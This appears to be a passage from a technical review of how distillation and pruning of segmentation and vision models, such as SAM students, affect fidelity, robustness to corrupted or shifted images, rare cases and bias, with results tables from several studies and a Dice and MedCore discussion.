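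The student scored 1.68 points below the teacher on average, but the difference varied widely between clips. On one clip the student was 0.17 points better, and on another it was 4.29 points worse, which increased errors by almost half. Yang and Hostens think the student preserves the teacher's behaviour proportionally, losing most where the teacher already struggled. This is hard to judge from four clips, and the largest loss was not on the teacher's worst clip. The scoring was also lenient about outlines, because it used bounding boxes and accepted any that overlapped the true box with an IoU of at least 0.5.

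The behaviour recognition system used the smallest DINOv3 encoder, a 21.6-million-parameter model that Meta had distilled from the 7-billion-parameter version. Only a small classifier was trained on the encoder's features, and it identified nine behaviours with 97.34% accuracy. That figure is probably optimistic, because each example was a window of three consecutive frames, neighbouring windows overlapped, and the random split could put one window in the training set and the next in the test set. Running, the rarest behaviour, had only 14 test windows and an F1 score of 77%.

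The evaluation includes no other barn, camera angle or breed. Yang and Hostens expect the compressed system to work for cattle and sheep after retraining only the behaviour classifier. SAM 3 may work on those animals, but its student learned to copy SAM 3's features from pigs in one pen, and nobody has tested the student's features on cattle.

### Why behaviour on other images stays open

Suppose a teacher computes |x|, the absolute value of a number, and the transfer set contains only positive numbers. A student has zero loss on this set whether it computes |x| or returns x unchanged, even though returning x gives −2 for an input of −2, where the teacher gives 2. The transfer set therefore doesn't determine which function the student learns, and that depends instead on the student's starting weights, its architecture and the details of training. Stanton and colleagues call this the identifiability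 problem.

What a student learns on clear streets may well help in fog, but the loss doesn't guarantee it, because it has no term for images outside the transfer set, the images used for distillation. The choice of transfer set affects the student's scores even among ordinary photographs. Zhou and colleagues trained the same student on similar numbers of images from SA-1B and from COCO. When prompted with a single click on COCO images, the student trained on SA-1B scored 48.2 and the one trained on COCO scored 50.8. With box prompts, they scored 76.7 and 76.1. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference for clicks to labelling, because COCO's annotators mark whole objects while SA-1B also includes parts, and a click doesn't specify which is wanted.

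An engineer who expects fog can add unlabelled foggy images to the transfer set, since the teacher's outputs serve as the targets. The student will then also copy the teacher's mistakes in fog, and the added images cover only the conditions the engineer thought of.

A student also has less capacity than its teacher. MobileSAM's encoder has less than 1% of its teacher's parameters, so it generally can't reproduce every feature on every image. As with pruning, rare cases contribute little to the average error, even when the transfer set includes them.

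The student's architecture also matters, because networks with different designs can score the same on familiar images but generalise differently to unfamiliar ones. A convolutional layer combines neighbouring pixels, while attention in a vision transformer can connect distant patches directly. Zhou and colleagues used the same method to train three students, one based on a transformer, one on convolutions and one on a mixture. All three scored between 82.7 and 83.5 on SA-1K with box prompts, but those scores don't show whether the students fail on the same images or how they would compare under distribution shift.

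### How closely students match on familiar data

Even on images like those it was trained on, a student often matches its teacher's predictions only loosely. Stanton and colleagues call this match fidelity and distinguish it from accuracy. One of their measures of fidelity is the share of test images on which both networks choose the same class. In an easy case, where both were small networks of the same design that read handwritten digits, the student agreed with its teacher more than 99% of the time once it had enough training images.

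They then used a larger classifier, ResNet-56, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The student again had the same design as the teacher, so a perfect copy was possible. Agreement stayed far below 99%, and adding artificially generated images to the transfer set improved it only modestly. With a small transfer set, the student was more accurate than its teacher, so it had not copied the teacher faithfully. They found similar results with another architecture, on ImageNet and on text, and they identify difficulty in optimisation as a key cause. The student's capacity was not the main obstacle in these experiments, but a SAM student is many times smaller than its teacher, so capacity may well add to the problem.

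Two accurate models agree on most images even if neither learned from the other, so agreement figures can overstate how much a student learned from its teacher. If one classifier is right on 95% of images and another on 75%, they must agree on at least 70%. Stanton and colleagues therefore also measured how closely each teacher agreed with a student of another, independently trained teacher. The studies of MobileSAM and EdgeSAM have no such control, although the SAM-B figure of 0.72 serves as a rough one.

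Newer studies confirm the gap but disagree about whether it affects performance. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) tested students with the same design as their teachers, and agreement always fell short of 100%. Students that matched their teachers more closely also gained more from distillation. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak, statistically insignificant link between fidelity and performance in language models. None of these studies examined segmentation. Fidelity matters for a safety case even if accuracy doesn't depend on it, because an engineer who relies on tests of the original model's robustness or confidence is assuming that the student behaves the same way.

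### Starting from the original, or from somewhere else

A distilled student usually starts as a different function from its teacher, often a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and training moves it towards the teacher on the transfer set. Pruning starts with the original model itself, so before the first cut the features are identical to the original's on every image, including images that the engineer doesn't have. Each cut then moves the pruned model away from the original.

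A lightly pruned model is therefore likely to stay closer to the original on unfamiliar images than a student with the same average accuracy. This becomes less likely as pruning gets heavier. For example, SlimSAM's weights come from SAM, but at 77% pruning much of its accuracy comes from training with the same kind of feature loss used to train a student, using less than a tenth as many images as MobileSAM.

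## Accuracy on shifted images after compression

Suppose a model scores 80% on clean images and 60% on shifted ones, and its compressed version scores 78% and 54%. An engineer who tests only clean images sees a loss of 2 points, but the loss on shifted images is 6 points, so the extra loss under shift is 4 points.

Researchers also express losses as shares of the original model's accuracy. The compressed model keeps 97.5% of the original's accuracy on clean images and 90% on shifted ones, so the loss is again larger on shifted images. But the choice between points and shares can change which loss is larger. A model that drops from 80 to 76 on clean images and from 40 to 37 on shifted ones loses fewer points on the shifted images (3 against 4) but a larger share (7.5% against 5%).

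An extra loss also doesn't prove that compression damaged the model's robustness, because models with lower clean accuracy usually have lower shifted accuracy too, compressed or not. To separate the two effects, a researcher needs an uncompressed model that matches the compressed model's 78% on clean images, such as a smaller network trained in the ordinary way or an earlier saved version of the original. If that model scores 57% on the shifted images, 3 of the 6 lost points are expected from the lower clean accuracy and the other 3 are specific to compression. All 6 points still matter to an engineer deciding whether to install the compressed model.

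### Prune potential

Most studies compress a model and then measure the loss. Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021), in *Lost in Pruning*, fixed the acceptable loss instead and measured how much of the network they could remove. They call the result the prune potential:

prune potential on a set of images = largest share of weights removed for which error(pruned) − error(original) ≤ 0.5 percentage points

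Prune potential was calculated separately for clean images and for each kind of corruption. If a network has a prune potential of 85% on clean images and 40% in fog, an engineer who prunes it by 85% based on the clean test has removed too much for fog. Lower clean accuracy can't explain much of the accuracy lost on corrupted images, since a network pruned to its clean limit is, by definition, at most half a point less accurate than the original on clean images.

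Liebenwein and colleagues tested nine convolutional networks. Six were classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and two were ImageNet classifiers. The ninth was DeepLabV3, a segmentation network with a ResNet-50 encoder, trained on the everyday photographs of Pascal VOC. They trained each network, then repeatedly pruned part of it and retrained it for as long as the initial training. Two of their four pruning methods removed individual weights, and the other two removed whole filters. In each pair, one method used only the size of the weights, and the other also used the network's activations on sample images.

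The corrupted test images contained noise, blur, weather effects or digital distortions such as JPEG compression, all at the middle of five severity levels. The table gives the prune potential of DeepLabV3, in percent.

| Pruning method | Clean images | Average over corruptions | Worst corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, by size | 58.9 | 11.6 | 0 |
| Weights, by size and activation | 43.0 | 11.5 | 0 |
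| Filters, by size | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Filters, by size and activation | 20.2 | 6.8 | 0 |

Liebenwein and colleagues could remove more than half of the weights within the allowed loss on clean images, but an average of only about a ninth on corrupted images. In the last row, testing only on clean images would have been misleading, because removing 20% of the parameters as whole filters improved IoU on those images by 0.25 points, yet the same network lost more than the allowed half point on at least one corruption.

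A prune potential of 0% means that even the smallest cut tested did too much harm, though a smaller one might not have. That smallest cut was probably about 20%, since the reported ratios suggest that each round removed about a fifth of DeepLabV3's remaining weights. The worst-corruption column is also vulnerable to chance, because it takes the lowest of more than a dozen noisy results. The averages are better evidence, and they show a large drop for the three methods that could prune the network at all.

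Prune potential also doesn't measure how badly a network fails, since missing the limit by 0.1 points counts the same as missing it by 10. To measure this, Liebenwein and colleagues calculated the extra loss under shift, as in the opening example. For ResNet20, a small CIFAR-10 classifier, the extra loss averaged over the corruptions could exceed 2 points with weight pruning and 3 points with filter pruning. The extra loss and its variation between runs both tended to grow with more pruning.

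### Networks that tolerate pruning, and networks that don't

Image corruption reduced prune potential much more for some classifiers than for others. When Liebenwein and colleagues pruned individual weights by size, the prune potential of the ImageNet classifier ResNet18 fell from 85.8% on clean images to an average of 63.6% on corrupted ones. The larger ResNet101 fell only from 81.6% to 76.8%. WRN16-8, a wide, shallow CIFAR-10 network, fell from 98.0% to 95.7% and could still lose 90% of its weights under the worst corruption. The researchers suggest that wide layers may absorb noise and that a shallow network amplifies it less, but they didn't test this explanation.

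The number of weights ResNet20 could lose also depended on the type of corruption. It was about the same for JPEG-compressed images as for clean ones, but almost zero under Gaussian, impulse or shot noise. Testing a pruned model on one type of corruption therefore doesn't show that it will be accurate on others.

Filter pruning generally had a lower prune potential than weight pruning. For ResNet101, removing filters by size gave a prune potential of 53.1% on clean images and 33.5% on corrupted ones. This is a problem for segmentation models on small hardware, where pruning usually saves time only if it removes whole units. DenseNet22, another CIFAR-10 classifier, was the one exception, tolerating more filter pruning on corrupted images (58.2%) than on clean ones (47.4%).

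Pruning doesn't always reduce accuracy more on shifted images than on unshifted ones, and two studies that use different networks, methods and pruning levels can reach opposite conclusions and both be right. Results are also mixed for adversarial images, which are deliberately altered to fool a network. Liebenwein and colleagues cite two studies in which pruned networks were at least as robust as the originals and three in which they were less robust.

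They also checked how closely a pruned network follows the original. For each of 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, they found the 10% of pixels that mattered most to one network's decision and showed only those pixels to another. The original's most important pixels were usually enough for its pruned versions to make a confident prediction, but not for a separately trained network of the same design. Results were similar on corrupted images. This supports the earlier suggestion that a lightly pruned model stays closer to the original than a separately trained one does. Even so, pruned networks that resembled their originals still lost extra accuracy on corrupted images.

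### Retraining on corrupted images

Liebenwein and colleagues then repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with corrupted images in both the initial training and the retraining. Each training image received either no corruption or one drawn at random from a fixed set. They tested on corruptions outside that set, such as fog, frost and defocus blur. The table gives the average prune potential on corrupted test images, in percent, for pruning by size.

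| Network | Weights, ordinary training | Weights, corrupted images added | Filters, ordinary training | Filters, corrupted images added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 66.7 | 84.7 | 55.3 | 34.4 |
| ResNet56 | 82.3 | 91.3 | 64.8 | 77.1 |
| ResNet110 | 77.9 | 93.2 | 68.5 | 81.7 |
| VGG16 | 80.9 | 97.0 | 66.3 | 41.5 |
| DenseNet22 | 76.0 | 72.7 | 58.2 | 20.0 |
| WRN16-8 | 95.7 | 97.0 | 75.7 | 64.8 |

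Training on corrupted images helped five of the six networks under weight pruning. It also greatly improved the worst cases. For example, VGG16's prune potential under its worst corruption rose from 0% to 96.8%. Under filter pruning, prune potential rose for two networks and fell for four. A fall doesn't necessarily mean that the pruned network got worse on corrupted images. The uncompressed network had also trained on them, so the pruned one probably had to match a higher standard, and the test covered fewer corruptions than before. Still, the results don't show that training on corrupted images makes filter pruning safe in general.

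The test corruptions also resembled the training ones. Both groups contained noise, blur, weather and digital effects, so a network tested on defocus blur had already trained on motion blur. Liebenwein and colleagues expect larger losses on corruptions unlike those used in training.

They end up with four guidelines:

1. Don't prune if unexpected shifts may occur in use.
2. Prune moderately if you know some of the shifts when you train and prune.
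3. Prune fully only if you can account for all of them.
4. Add varied or corrupted images during retraining, so that the network can lose more weights safely.

Taken literally, the first rule forbids pruning for any car on a public road. It is based on a comparison with the original network, which may be too large to run in the car. The practical alternative is often another small network, and *Lost in Pruning* doesn't test whether one trained from scratch would do better than a pruned one. The paper's advice to hold back whole types of shift for testing, as well as individual images, is easier to follow.

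Of the nine networks, DeepLabV3 is the closest to a segmentation foundation model, but it is a convolutional network trained on a small dataset. SAM's encoder could have more spare capacity, as WRN16-8 does, or it could have less because its task is broader.

### Distilled students and training time

*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) compared two groups of small vision transformers on shifted images. All of them were trained to classify photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. One group started with all of their teacher's weights and was then fine-tuned (trained further). The other group, the distilled students, started from random weights and learned to classify the images while copying the teacher's attention maps, which describe how much each patch of an image draws on every other patch.

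The students were the same size as the teacher, so the experiment shows the effect of copying without any compression. Some of the gap between a compressed student and its teacher could therefore come from the training method rather than the smaller size.

On average, the distilled students' attention maps were 97 times closer to the teacher's than the fine-tuned networks' maps were, by a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions. Ponnock then tested all the networks on four sets of shifted images: difficult natural photographs (ImageNet-A), artworks and cartoons (ImageNet-R), sketches (ImageNet-Sketch), and new photographs collected by ImageNet's original procedure (ImageNet-V2). The robustness score is accuracy on shifted images divided by clean accuracy on the same classes, averaged over the four sets. Each table cell gives clean accuracy in percent, then the robustness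 score. The three runs used different random seeds, and the early stop came when clean accuracy appeared to level off.

| Run | Epoch of early stop | Fine-tuned | Distilled, early stop | Distilled, all 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 145 | 89.2; 0.494 | 82.5; 0.437 | 88.5; 0.490 |
| 2 | 220 | 89.0; 0.491 | 86.1; 0.459 | 87.9; 0.490 |
| 3 | 290 | 89.3; 0.496 | 88.0; 0.478 | 88.3; 0.485 |

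The distilled students were clearly less robust after the early stop, by 0.018 to 0.058, but the gap was only 0.001 to 0.011 after full training. Much of the apparent weakness of distillation therefore came from stopping too soon. Between epochs 119 and 174 of the first run, clean accuracy rose by 1.2 points while the robustness score rose by 3.5 points, so a stopping rule based on clean accuracy would miss most of the improvement. According to Ponnock, an earlier benchmark of distillation under shift did not examine training length.

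Saved versions of each network made it possible to compare fine-tuning and distillation at equal clean accuracy. At about 88%, the fine-tuned networks' robustness scores differed from the distilled students' by +0.4, −0.3 and +0.5 points, which is too small and inconsistent to favour either method. At the lower accuracies the students had reached when their training was stopped early, the differences ranged from −1.5 to +2.4 points.

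Ponnock found a 2-point difference in robustness scores between two fine-tuned networks with almost identical clean accuracy. One was halfway through its training, and the other was at the end of a shorter schedule. A fair comparison should therefore use models that have finished training, as well as matching their clean accuracy.

The average is near zero, but some gaps remain. On ImageNet-A, the fine-tuned networks still led the fully trained students by 2.5 to 3.8 points. On artificially corrupted images, a fine-tuned network scored 0.755, the three fully trained students scored between 0.707 and 0.712, and a network trained without any teacher scored 0.722. The scores for the fine-tuned network and the network without a teacher come from single runs, so the order is uncertain. Still, full training closed most of the gap on natural shifts but did not close it on corruptions.

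Ponnock also changed the students' attention maps by penalising different patches for attending to the same places. The maps changed substantially, but Ponnock detected no change in robustness, although the experiment could rule out only effects larger than a few points for any one setting. A student's close match to its teacher on the signal it was trained to copy therefore does not necessarily determine its accuracy on shifted images.

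### Teachers that make the student worse

The choice of teacher also affects accuracy on shifted images. In *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried the same kind of copying with 20 teachers from 11 families. Each student was the same size as its teacher, as in Ponnock's experiment. On clean ImageNet photographs, teachers from seven families, including SAM, produced more accurate students than training with no teacher, while those from the other four, including DINOv2 and CLIP, produced less accurate ones.

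The table shows how accurate students were on shifted images, in percent, after 100 epochs of distillation from each of four teachers. DeiT and DINO are vision transformers that predate DINOv2. The teacher in the last column is a version of DINOv2 with extra tokens called registers.

| Test images | No teacher | DeiT | DINO | DINOv2 | DINOv2 with registers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 9.2 | 17.6 | 17.2 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
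| ImageNet-R | 35.9 | 42.3 | 42.8 | 32.8 | 32.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 22.1 | 29.7 | 29.4 | 19.5 | 19.0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 63.9 | 69.5 | 69.9 | 61.4 | 61.6 |

The student distilled from DINOv2 scored 3.2 points lower on ImageNet-A and 2.5 points lower on ImageNet-V2 than the student trained without a teacher. These are relative drops of 35% and 4%. The students also differed in accuracy on clean images, so the table doesn't show whether the drops on shifted images were larger than the difference in clean accuracy would explain.

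Qin and colleagues traced the failures to mismatched teacher and student designs. DINOv2, for example, has small scaling layers that the standard student lacked. When they added the missing parts to the students, with random starting values, copying then helped in all four families. The parts didn't help a student without a teacher, so they seem to matter because they let the student use the attention it copied.

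Students of SAM, such as EdgeSAM, often differ even more from their teacher in design. They copy features or masks, not attention maps, so the same failure may not occur. But the result is a reason to test each teacher-student pair, since a student can perform poorly even when its teacher performs well.

### SAM and SAM 2 on corrupted images

A compressed SAM can fail on blurred images simply because the original SAM does. In *On the Robustness of Segment Anything*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2023) measured how well the uncompressed SAM-H segments images with 15 types of corruption at five severities. They used 11,186 images from SA-1B and 200 street scenes from the KITTI driving dataset, and prompted the model with one random point inside an object. The table gives the object's IoU, in percent, for some of the corruptions at the highest severity.

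| Corruption | SA-1B | KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1 | 56.9 |
| Fog | 87.9 | 56.0 |
| Brightness | 86.1 | 57.1 |
| JPEG compression | 81.0 | 48.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 75.1 | 47.9 |
| Snow | 73.7 | 51.5 |
| Defocus blur | 69.0 | 41.6 |
| Motion blur | 61.2 | 40.1 |
| Zoom blur | 29.2 | 36.5 |

Fog and brightness changes hardly affected SAM, but it did badly on blur, which is a concern for any camera on a moving vehicle. Huang and colleagues describe SAM's robustness to everything except blur as remarkable. They base that judgement partly on a score that averages the IoU of the object with the IoU of the background. The background is usually large and easy to segment, so the average understates losses on the object. On KITTI, severe motion blur lowers the averaged score by 8.8 points but the object's own IoU by 16.8. Testing a compressed model with the averaged score would understate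 a similar loss by about half.

The figures may also overstate SAM's accuracy in deployment, because Huang and colleagues compared all of SAM's masks for each point with the true mask and kept the best. A deployed system has to choose by predicted IoU instead. If corruption or compression makes predicted IoU less reliable, the system's accuracy will be lower than in this test.

Newer models aren't necessarily as fragile. In *SAM 2 in Robotic Surgery*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested SAM 2 on images of surgical instruments and compared it with their earlier results for SAM. Both models received a box around each instrument. The table gives the IoU, in percent, for separating instruments from background, with corruptions at the highest severity. The last row is the unweighted mean of the 18 corruption scores.

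| Images | SAM | SAM 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 89.4 | 90.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 57.1 | 68.1 |
| JPEG compression | 56.8 | 65.2 |
| Motion blur | 66.3 | 71.5 |
| Zoom blur | 71.6 | 73.4 |
| Brightness | 86.4 | 88.6 |
| Average of 18 corruptions | 70.4 | 77.6 |

SAM and SAM 2 are less than a point apart on clean images, but SAM 2 is about 7 points better on corrupted ones. It was also almost three times as fast, so a faster model can be more robust. However, Meta gave SAM 2 a new design and new training rather than compressing SAM, so the comparison doesn't show how compression affects either model.

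Another weakness of the comparison is that Yu and colleagues no longer had the corrupted images from their SAM study and had to generate new ones, so the two models may have processed slightly different images. They believe the overall statistics are consistent, but one result gives some reason for doubt. Under the most severe frost, SAM 2 scored 89.5, almost as high as on clean images, while SAM scored 76.8. A difference in the frost images could explain some of that gap.

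Zoom blur harmed SAM most on SA-1B, but noise and JPEG compression did more damage on the surgical images. The two studies used different images and different prompts, so either could explain the difference. Engineers therefore can't assume that the most harmful corruptions in one application will be the most harmful in another.

SAM 2 segmented video much less accurately when Yu and colleagues prompted it with only one point in the first frame. Its IoU was 65.2 on clean video and 18.5 under severe Gaussian noise. Some corrupted videos scored higher than the clean ones, including 72.3 for one level of changed brightness. With such a weak prompt, differences of several points may be due to chance, so a single run could easily hide or exaggerate the effect of compression.

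### A matched test for compressed SAM models

The papers that introduced MobileSAM, EfficientSAM, EdgeSAM and SlimSAM give scores only for ordinary images. We can't calculate how much extra accuracy compression loses on shifted images by combining those scores with SAM's results on corrupted images, because neither set includes compressed models tested on shifted images.

A direct test would run the original and compressed models on the same clean and corrupted images, with the same prompts and the same rule for choosing a mask. It should include clicks as well as boxes, since the gap between EdgeSAM and SAM depended heavily on the prompt. It should also include several levels of blur, because the original SAM already performs poorly on blurred images. Natural shifts, such as images from a new hospital or in real fog, should be included too, because Ponnock's student models did relatively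 better on natural shifts than on artificial corruptions.

To find out whether compression itself causes the extra loss, researchers would need a third model with about the same clean accuracy as the compressed one. SAM-B is a reasonable candidate for comparison with MobileSAM, because the two agreed with SAM-H about equally well. SlimSAM is compressed from SAM-B, so testing its 50% and 77% versions alongside SAM-B would show whether accuracy under shift starts to fall at a lower level of compression than accuracy on clean images. If MobileSAM and SAM-B scored the same on clean images but MobileSAM lost 5 points more under blur, the likely causes would be the distillation, the new encoder design or its much smaller size. Training the same small encoder on masks alone, without a teacher, would help separate the effect of distillation from the other two.

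## Failures on boundaries, thin structures and rare cases

Compression can also do concentrated damage on familiar images, which an average score may hide. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) looked for such damage in image classifiers in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*. For ImageNet, they trained 30 unpruned copies of ResNet-50 and 30 more at each of several pruning levels, each from new random starting weights. They pruned by gradually removing the smallest weights during training.

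### Images on which pruned and unpruned classifiers disagree

Two training runs never produce quite the same network, so one pruned network will disagree with one unpruned network on many images by chance. Hooker and colleagues therefore compared a group of 30 pruned networks with a group of 30 unpruned ones. For each test image, they found the class that each group predicted most often. If the two classes differed, they called the image a pruning-identified exemplar. The definition does not use the true label, so pruning may have made the group's most common prediction wrong, made it right, or changed it from one wrong class to another.

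They also looked for classes that pruning affected more or less than average. For each class, they subtracted a network's overall accuracy from its accuracy on that class, then used a t-test to check whether pruning had changed the difference. The table gives their ImageNet results.

| Weights removed | Exemplars (of 50,000 images) | Classes affected (of 1,000) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | – | 76.68 |
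| 30% | 1,819 | 68 | 76.46 |
| 50% | 2,193 | 170 | 75.87 |
| 70% | 3,073 | 372 | 75.02 |
| 90% | 5,136 | 637 | 72.60 |

At 50% pruning, accuracy drops by 0.81 points, a net loss of about 400 correct predictions, but the most common prediction changes on 2,193 images. Relative to the average, a few of the affected classes do much worse and others do slightly better.

The results for light pruning are weaker evidence than they look. The t-test used a 5% significance level, so about 50 of the 1,000 classes would appear affected by chance, not many fewer than the 68 found after light pruning. Storing the weights as 16-bit numbers, which barely changes a network, produced 58 affected classes and 2,019 exemplars. This is more exemplars than 30% pruning produced, so many of the exemplars at low pruning levels probably come from chance differences between groups of networks. The counts at 90% pruning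 are well above these levels.

The exemplars were also hard to classify before pruning. An unpruned network classified only 39.8% of the 90% exemplars correctly, against 76.8% of all test images. To find out what makes them hard, Hooker and colleagues asked 85 volunteers to describe 1,230 images without knowing which were exemplars:

| Property | Exemplars (%) | Other images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Several objects in the image | 59.2 | 39.5 |
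| Requires a fine distinction between similar classes | 43.6 | 8.9 |
| Wrong or inadequate label | 20.1 | 8.9 |
| Blur, overlaid text or other corruption | 13.7 | 14.4 |

Some of these changed predictions are harmless. If a photograph shows both a canoe and a paddle, a network that switches from one label to the other hasn't necessarily got worse. Segmentation tests have similar ambiguities, since a click on a van's door could be meant to select the door or the whole van. But a network that can no longer distinguish a rock crab from a fiddler crab has lost an ability. Counting changed predictions doesn't separate harmless changes from lost abilities, so someone has to look at the images.

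### Noise and naturally difficult photographs

Hooker and colleagues then tested the pruned networks on ImageNet-C, a version of the ImageNet test set with artificial corruptions such as noise, blur and weather effects. The table compares unpruned networks with networks that had 90% of their weights removed.

| Images | Unpruned (%) | 90% pruned (%) | Points lost | Share lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
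| Clean | 76.68 | 72.60 | 4.08 | 5.3 |
| Impulse noise | 42.23 | 25.29 | 16.94 | 40.1 |
| Shot noise | 43.82 | 30.80 | 13.02 | 29.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 45.43 | 32.88 | 12.55 | 27.6 |
| Fog | 56.21 | 50.36 | 5.85 | 10.4 |
| Zoom blur | 37.16 | 31.78 | 5.38 | 14.5 |
| Brightness | 69.49 | 64.12 | 5.37 | 7.7 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 40.89 | 36.87 | 4.02 | 9.8 |

The paper's main text reports the 40% drop for shot noise, but the appendix shows that it was for impulse noise. Pruning did far more harm on noisy images than on clean ones, whether the loss is measured in percentage points or as a share of accuracy. For the other corruptions, the comparison depends on which measure is used. Under frosted-glass blur, the pruned networks lost about as many points as on clean images but almost twice the share of their accuracy. Liebenwein and colleagues also found that noise was the worst case for a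 small pruned classifier, so noisy images, such as those from a camera at night, are an obvious test for a pruned model.

The result on ImageNet-A is harder to interpret. The unpruned networks correctly classified only 0.89% of its 7,500 natural photographs, and networks pruned by 90% correctly classified 0.36%. This is a relative drop of 60%, but it amounts to about 40 images. Top-five accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the true class is among the network's five best guesses, has a less extreme baseline and fell from 7.56% to 4.47%. Pruning clearly did harm here, but ImageNet-A is a poor measure of how much because the unpruned networks already fail almost completely on it.

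### Rare diseases

ImageNet's photographs are spread fairly evenly over its classes, but some medical findings are much rarer than others. In *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?*, Holste, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used two collections of chest X-rays in which some findings had fewer than 100 training images and others more than 70,000. They trained 30 ResNet-50 classifiers on each collection, then removed the smallest weights.

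Average precision summarises how well a classifier ranks images with a disease above images without it. The mean over all diseases showed no significant drop until pruning had removed 65% of the weights in one image collection and 60% in the other. Rare diseases tended to lose a fifth of their average precision at lower pruning levels than common ones. The rank correlation between a disease's frequency in training and the pruning level at which this loss occurred was 0.61 in one collection and 0.93 in the other. Rare diseases also lost more than common ones at 95% pruning.

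Pruning's effect on accuracy for a disease also seemed to depend on which other diseases occur with it. Pneumomediastinum, or air in the space between the lungs, is much rarer than emphysema, but the two often occur together, and the model's accuracy on both fell along similar curves as pruning increased. The mean squared difference between the curves was 0.18, compared with about 0.58 expected from the diseases' difference in frequency alone. One explanation is that the network uses some of the same features for both diseases. Pruning is more likely to keep features used to detect a common disease, which would also help detect the rare one.

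Holste and colleagues also identified the 5% of images on which unpruned and 90%-pruned networks agreed least about the ranking of diseases. The five rarest findings were 3 to 15 times as common in these images as in the rest, and images with four or more findings were 3.2 times as common. But mean performance had already dropped sharply at 90% pruning, so an ordinary acceptance test would probably have rejected these networks. The result by disease frequency is more relevant to a model that passes such a test.

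Six radiologists reviewed 240 of the X-rays. They rated the affected images as slightly worse in quality and harder to diagnose, and agreed with their labels slightly less often. The abstract reports these differences as findings, but none was statistically significant, so an engineer can't use them to dismiss the affected X-rays as bad images or bad labels.

### Under-represented groups

If rare cases come mostly from one group of people, pruning could harm that group more than others. Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, tested this on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled for 40 attributes such as "wavy hair" and "wearing necktie". They trained ResNet-18 classifiers and removed between 80% and 99.5% of the weights.

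Iofinova and colleagues mainly measured bias amplification, the degree to which a classifier exaggerates an existing association. They calculated it for gender, age, weight and pale skin. For example, if women make up 60% of the people whose photographs are labelled "wavy hair" but 65% of the people to whom a classifier assigns that label, its bias amplification is 0.05.

Pruning 90% of the weights from classifiers that predicted all 40 attributes together added little bias. Bias amplification rose slightly between 90% and 95% sparsity and more clearly above that. This increase did not show up in average accuracy, which was 90.4% for the unpruned network and 91.1% at 99.5% sparsity. Over the same range, the networks predicted the less common value of an attribute less often. On average, the unpruned networks predicted it 90% as often as it occurred, and the most heavily pruned networks 81%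 as often.

These results are milder than those of Hooker and colleagues, who found that accuracy on CelebA had fallen by the time 90% of the weights were pruned. Iofinova and colleagues attribute the difference to longer training and to ranking weights across the whole network, whereas the earlier study pruned each layer separately. So the pruning level alone doesn't determine the harm. Bias also depended on the training task. Unpruned networks that predicted a single attribute, such as "oval face", had about three times the gender bias of those that predicted all 40 attributes, and pruning hardly changed it.

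The original network's behavior helped predict where pruning would cause problems. Attributes with more bias before pruning usually had more bias afterwards, and the images on which pruning changed the usual prediction were often ones on which the original network was already uncertain. Iofinova and colleagues used human labels in place of the predictions for the 5% of images on which the original network was least certain, which reduced the average bias amplification of the 99.5%-sparse networks by 23%.

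A network with low bias amplification can still make more errors on one group than another, because the metric measures who receives a label. The study also covers only classifiers, so it doesn't show whether a pruned segmentation model outlines pedestrians or skin lesions equally well across groups.

### Why Dice misses a displaced outline

A segmentation model can find the right object and still draw the outline in the wrong place. How much this lowers Dice depends on the object's shape. Suppose a predicted mask is one pixel too small on every side. For a disc with a radius of 50 pixels, and for a long strip 4 pixels wide, Dice is

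disc: 2 · 49² / (50² + 49²) = 0.98

strip: 2 · 2 / (4 + 2) = 0.67

The same outline error barely lowers the Dice score of a large, compact object but greatly lowers that of a thin structure. If a test set consists mainly of large, compact objects, its average Dice is therefore a poor measure of how well a model segments blood vessels, cables or lane markings.

MedCore, the method by which Zhang and colleagues prune MedSAM, starts from a formula for how far an outline moves. The mask decoder gives every pixel a logit, which is positive inside the predicted object and negative outside, so the outline lies where the logit is zero. Write s for the original logit, |∇s| for its slope across the outline (how much it changes per pixel), and δ for the change in the logit caused by pruning. At a distance u inwards from the old outline, the original logit is about u·|∇s|. The new outline lies where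 the new logit is zero:

u·|∇s| + δ = 0

u = −δ / |∇s|

The minus sign means that a higher logit moves the outline outwards. If pruning changes the logit by 1, the outline moves 0.5 pixels where the slope is 2 and 10 pixels where the slope is 0.1. Shallow slopes are probably most common where the image has a faint edge, as when a tumour fades into surrounding tissue.

The formula is a first-order approximation, so it holds only for small changes. An outline that moves 10 pixels may cross areas with quite different slopes, so the predicted distance is best read as a sign that the outline is unstable. Zhang and colleagues also point out that heavy pruning can break a mask into pieces or delete part of it, which the formula doesn't cover.

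### How MedCore scores heads and neurons

MedCore uses the weights of both MedSAM and the original SAM to evaluate each attention head and each group of feed-forward connections. It estimates how much the loss would rise if the weights in that head or group were set to zero, and how much it would rise if they were reset to their original SAM values. A large rise after resetting suggests that the medical training changed something important in that head or group.

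MedCore estimates both costs with Fisher scores. With F for a weight's average squared gradient on the scoring images, w for the weight itself, and M and S for MedSAM and SAM, the estimates are

zero cost ≈ ½ · Σ F_M · w_M²

reset cost ≈ ½ · Σ √(F_M · F_S) · (w_M − w_S)²

score = α · zero cost + (1 − α) · reset cost

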